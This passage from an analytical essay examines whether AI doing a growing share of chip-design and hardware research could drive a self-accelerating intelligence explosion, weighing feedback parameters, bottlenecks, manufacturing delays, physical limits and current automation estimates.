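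The 20% figure also depends on β_H, which comes from the historical growth in transistor counts. Transistors are only part of what makes a chip useful for AI, and other measures give different results. If research effort kept growing at its old rate of about 7% a year, Dally's threefold gain from manufacturing over 12 years gives an r of 1.4, and AI would have to do 73% of the research to pass the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% annual growth in performance per dollar gives an r of 5.9, which lowers the required share to 17%.

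Research effort may well have grown faster than 7% a year during the AI boom, and if so, both values of r are too high. At a hypothetical 20% a year, Epoch AI's estimate would give an r of only 2.2, which puts the line at 46%. The manufacturing gains would give an r of 0.5, and progress would then fade even if AI did all the research.

Hardware research also includes many kinds of work. The data behind β_H cover TSMC's work on manufacturing processes and ASML's on the machines that print circuits, as well as the circuit design in which AI agents have made most of their progress. If chip design accounted for a third of hardware research (an invented share), AI would have to do 60% of all chip design to reach 20% of hardware research overall.

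In this model, AI counts as doing a share of the research only if it completes those tasks without people and the amount of work it does grows as computing gets cheaper. An engineer who uses a language model to write tests every day but still checks each one adds very little to f_H.

### Can the remaining tasks hold everything up?

The derivation above assumes that plenty of one kind of research can make up for a shortage of another. If AI does 20% of the tasks and produces a million times as much on them, total research effort rises about 16-fold, even if people do the other 80% no faster. That is implausible for a chip project in which every design must wait for approval from the same small group of people.

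*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) offers a model in which such bottlenecks matter more. Its parameter θ sets how well one task can make up for another. When θ is 0, the tasks combine as in the derivation. When θ is −1, their times add up, so making one task instant saves only the time it used to take. In that case, if a fifth of the work became instant and nobody moved money or people to the rest, research would go 1.25 times as fast.

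Jones does let laboratories move their money, which raises the limit. He starts with a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and other non-labour inputs, and asks what would happen if all machines, including AI, became infinitely productive at their tasks. With θ at −1:

largest initial speed-up = 1 / (2/3 × share of today's human tasks that people still do)²

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest initial speed-up |
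|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 20% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

In this model, the 20% that starts an explosion in the other model makes research at most 3.5 times as fast, even with infinitely capable machines. Making AI better at tasks it already does soon stops helping much, but extending it to more kinds of tasks helps a great deal.

The evidence for a θ of about −1 comes from an earlier study that estimated it for hundreds of fields of science and technology. That study looked at how differences between team members affected results, so it may not apply to machines. Jones adds that a computer takes a minute to do regression calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, but his own field, economics, hasn't sped up nearly as much. Similarly, Intel didn't bring out new processors any faster as software took over more of the design work.

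Laboratory equipment could also be a bottleneck. If AI can replace only half of the non-labour inputs, Jones calculates that the 2.25 in the first row drops to 1.44. This matters for chips because process research needs wafers, lithography machines and factory time. Davidson and colleagues assumed that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. If the other 40% stayed the same and θ were −1, even infinitely good AI doing all the thinking could at first make hardware research only about six times as fast.

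A sixfold speedup would still be extraordinary, fitting six years of progress into one, at least until ideas became harder to find. But it would happen only once and would not make each round faster than the one before.

### How fast automation would have to advance

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, because the tasks people still do then never become scarce enough to hold up everything else. Jones's formula supports this reasoning, since each halving of what people still do raises the limit fourfold.

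Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the share it spends on an input shows how much the results depend on it. The f_H in the condition is therefore roughly AI's share of spending on hardware research, and with a θ of −1 this share falls as AI gets cheaper.

Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks at the same cost as people, and so accounts for 20% of the spending. If it then becomes 100 times cheaper but takes on no new tasks, its share of spending falls to 2.4% under Jones's equations. The hardware term falls from 1 to 0.12, and a loop that was just sustaining itself fades. To keep the term at 1, AI would have to do 71% of the tasks by then.

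So 20% may be enough to reach the line but not to stay there. Whether AI could get from 20% to 71% in time depends on what the remaining tasks are. If they are mostly writing RTL and tests, it could happen within a few years, but deciding what a chip is for, or waiting for an experimental wafer, would be much harder to hand over to AI.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) interpret the result similarly in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They accept that automating software and hardware research fast enough could in principle set off an explosion despite bottlenecks, but add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

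### Delays rule out infinity but not acceleration

Most of these models treat improvement as continuous, as if a better chip started helping its designers the moment they thought of it. Ord shows that if each turn of the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of turns fit into any finite period. Each turn adds a finite amount, so progress can't become infinite by any date, however large the gains are. Infinite progress would require the turns to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

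This is a good reason not to take the infinity in the six-year simulation literally, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress. The first table in this section already includes a fixed delay, because new chips come into use only at the end of each year. With an r of 4, chips still become 3,200 times better in six years. This kind of growth accelerates but doesn't become infinite in a finite time, and Ord considers it the usual outcome for a strong loop with a fixed delay.

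The table is also unrealistic because it shows chips becoming 60 times better between the fifth year and the sixth. That would probably require a new manufacturing process, not just a cleverer design, and some parts of the loop take much longer than a year. Ord estimates that it takes decades to design a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method ASML's machines use to print the finest circuits. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up for a while as AI replaced people, settle at a fast but steady rate once turns of the loop could get no shorter, and then level off.

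Forethought argues that the slowest part need not set the pace, because AI will take over the quickest kinds of research first and the resulting progress will help shorten the slow ones. Factories can often start on a new chip design without new machines, whereas a change in ASML's technology has to wait until companies have built and installed the equipment. The slowest work, basic research on materials, contributes only a small part of the progress.

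The reply is convincing for chip design but less so for lithography, because Forethought counts ASML's research among the larger sources of progress, and that research is slow. If designers used up the improvements available on existing processes, the loop would stall until new processes were ready.

Forethought also describes a gradual scenario, in which software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves. Acceleration begins only once robots can build factories, and it starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. In a faster scenario, software improves so much within months that the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

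### How much better could chips get?

The loop can speed up only while there is still something to improve. The six orders of magnitude of improvement that Forethought estimates for chip technology would bring chips close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might allow further improvement.

The current kind of chip allows only about two of the six orders of magnitude of improvement. At 49% a year, a hundredfold improvement would take less than 12 years and a millionfold one about 35. If progress were ten times as fast, the hundredfold improvement would take 14 months. A strong loop could therefore soon reach the limits of today's silicon chips, and engineers would then need a quite different technology to make further progress.

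The value of r may matter most here. The historical value of 5 comes from decades when engineers knew fairly well how to make the next transistor smaller, and nobody knows what the returns would be on a new kind of device. An AI that was very good at designing silicon chips might have to start again with slow physical experiments, and the loop could stall for years with four orders of magnitude still to go.

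### How much of the research does AI do now?

Companies have begun to measure how much of their software research and development AI does. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that Anthropic's AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the software loop is already strong enough to accelerate by itself. They measure a model's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for the loop to accelerate. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. That works out at 9% a point, which is below the threshold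 even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. However, the benefit per point seems to be rising. The analysis doesn't include hardware, which they leave for future work.

Chan and colleagues give no equivalent of Anthropic's 26% for hardware research. A useful figure would have to cover Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and many of their suppliers, and weight each task by its cost. The available evidence from chip design suggests the share is still fairly low. Few participants in the verification survey described earlier had integrated AI broadly, and the EDA companies' most autonomous agents were only just reaching customers.

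A guess at least shows how far the sum in the condition might be from 1. Suppose chip design is a third of hardware research and AI does a quarter of that design work without help, which is probably generous. AI would then do about 8% of all hardware research, which adds 0.42 to the sum. If Anthropic's 26% were typical of AI software research, that would add another 0.26, for a total of 0.68. With nothing else changed, the sum would reach 1 when AI did about 15% of hardware research.
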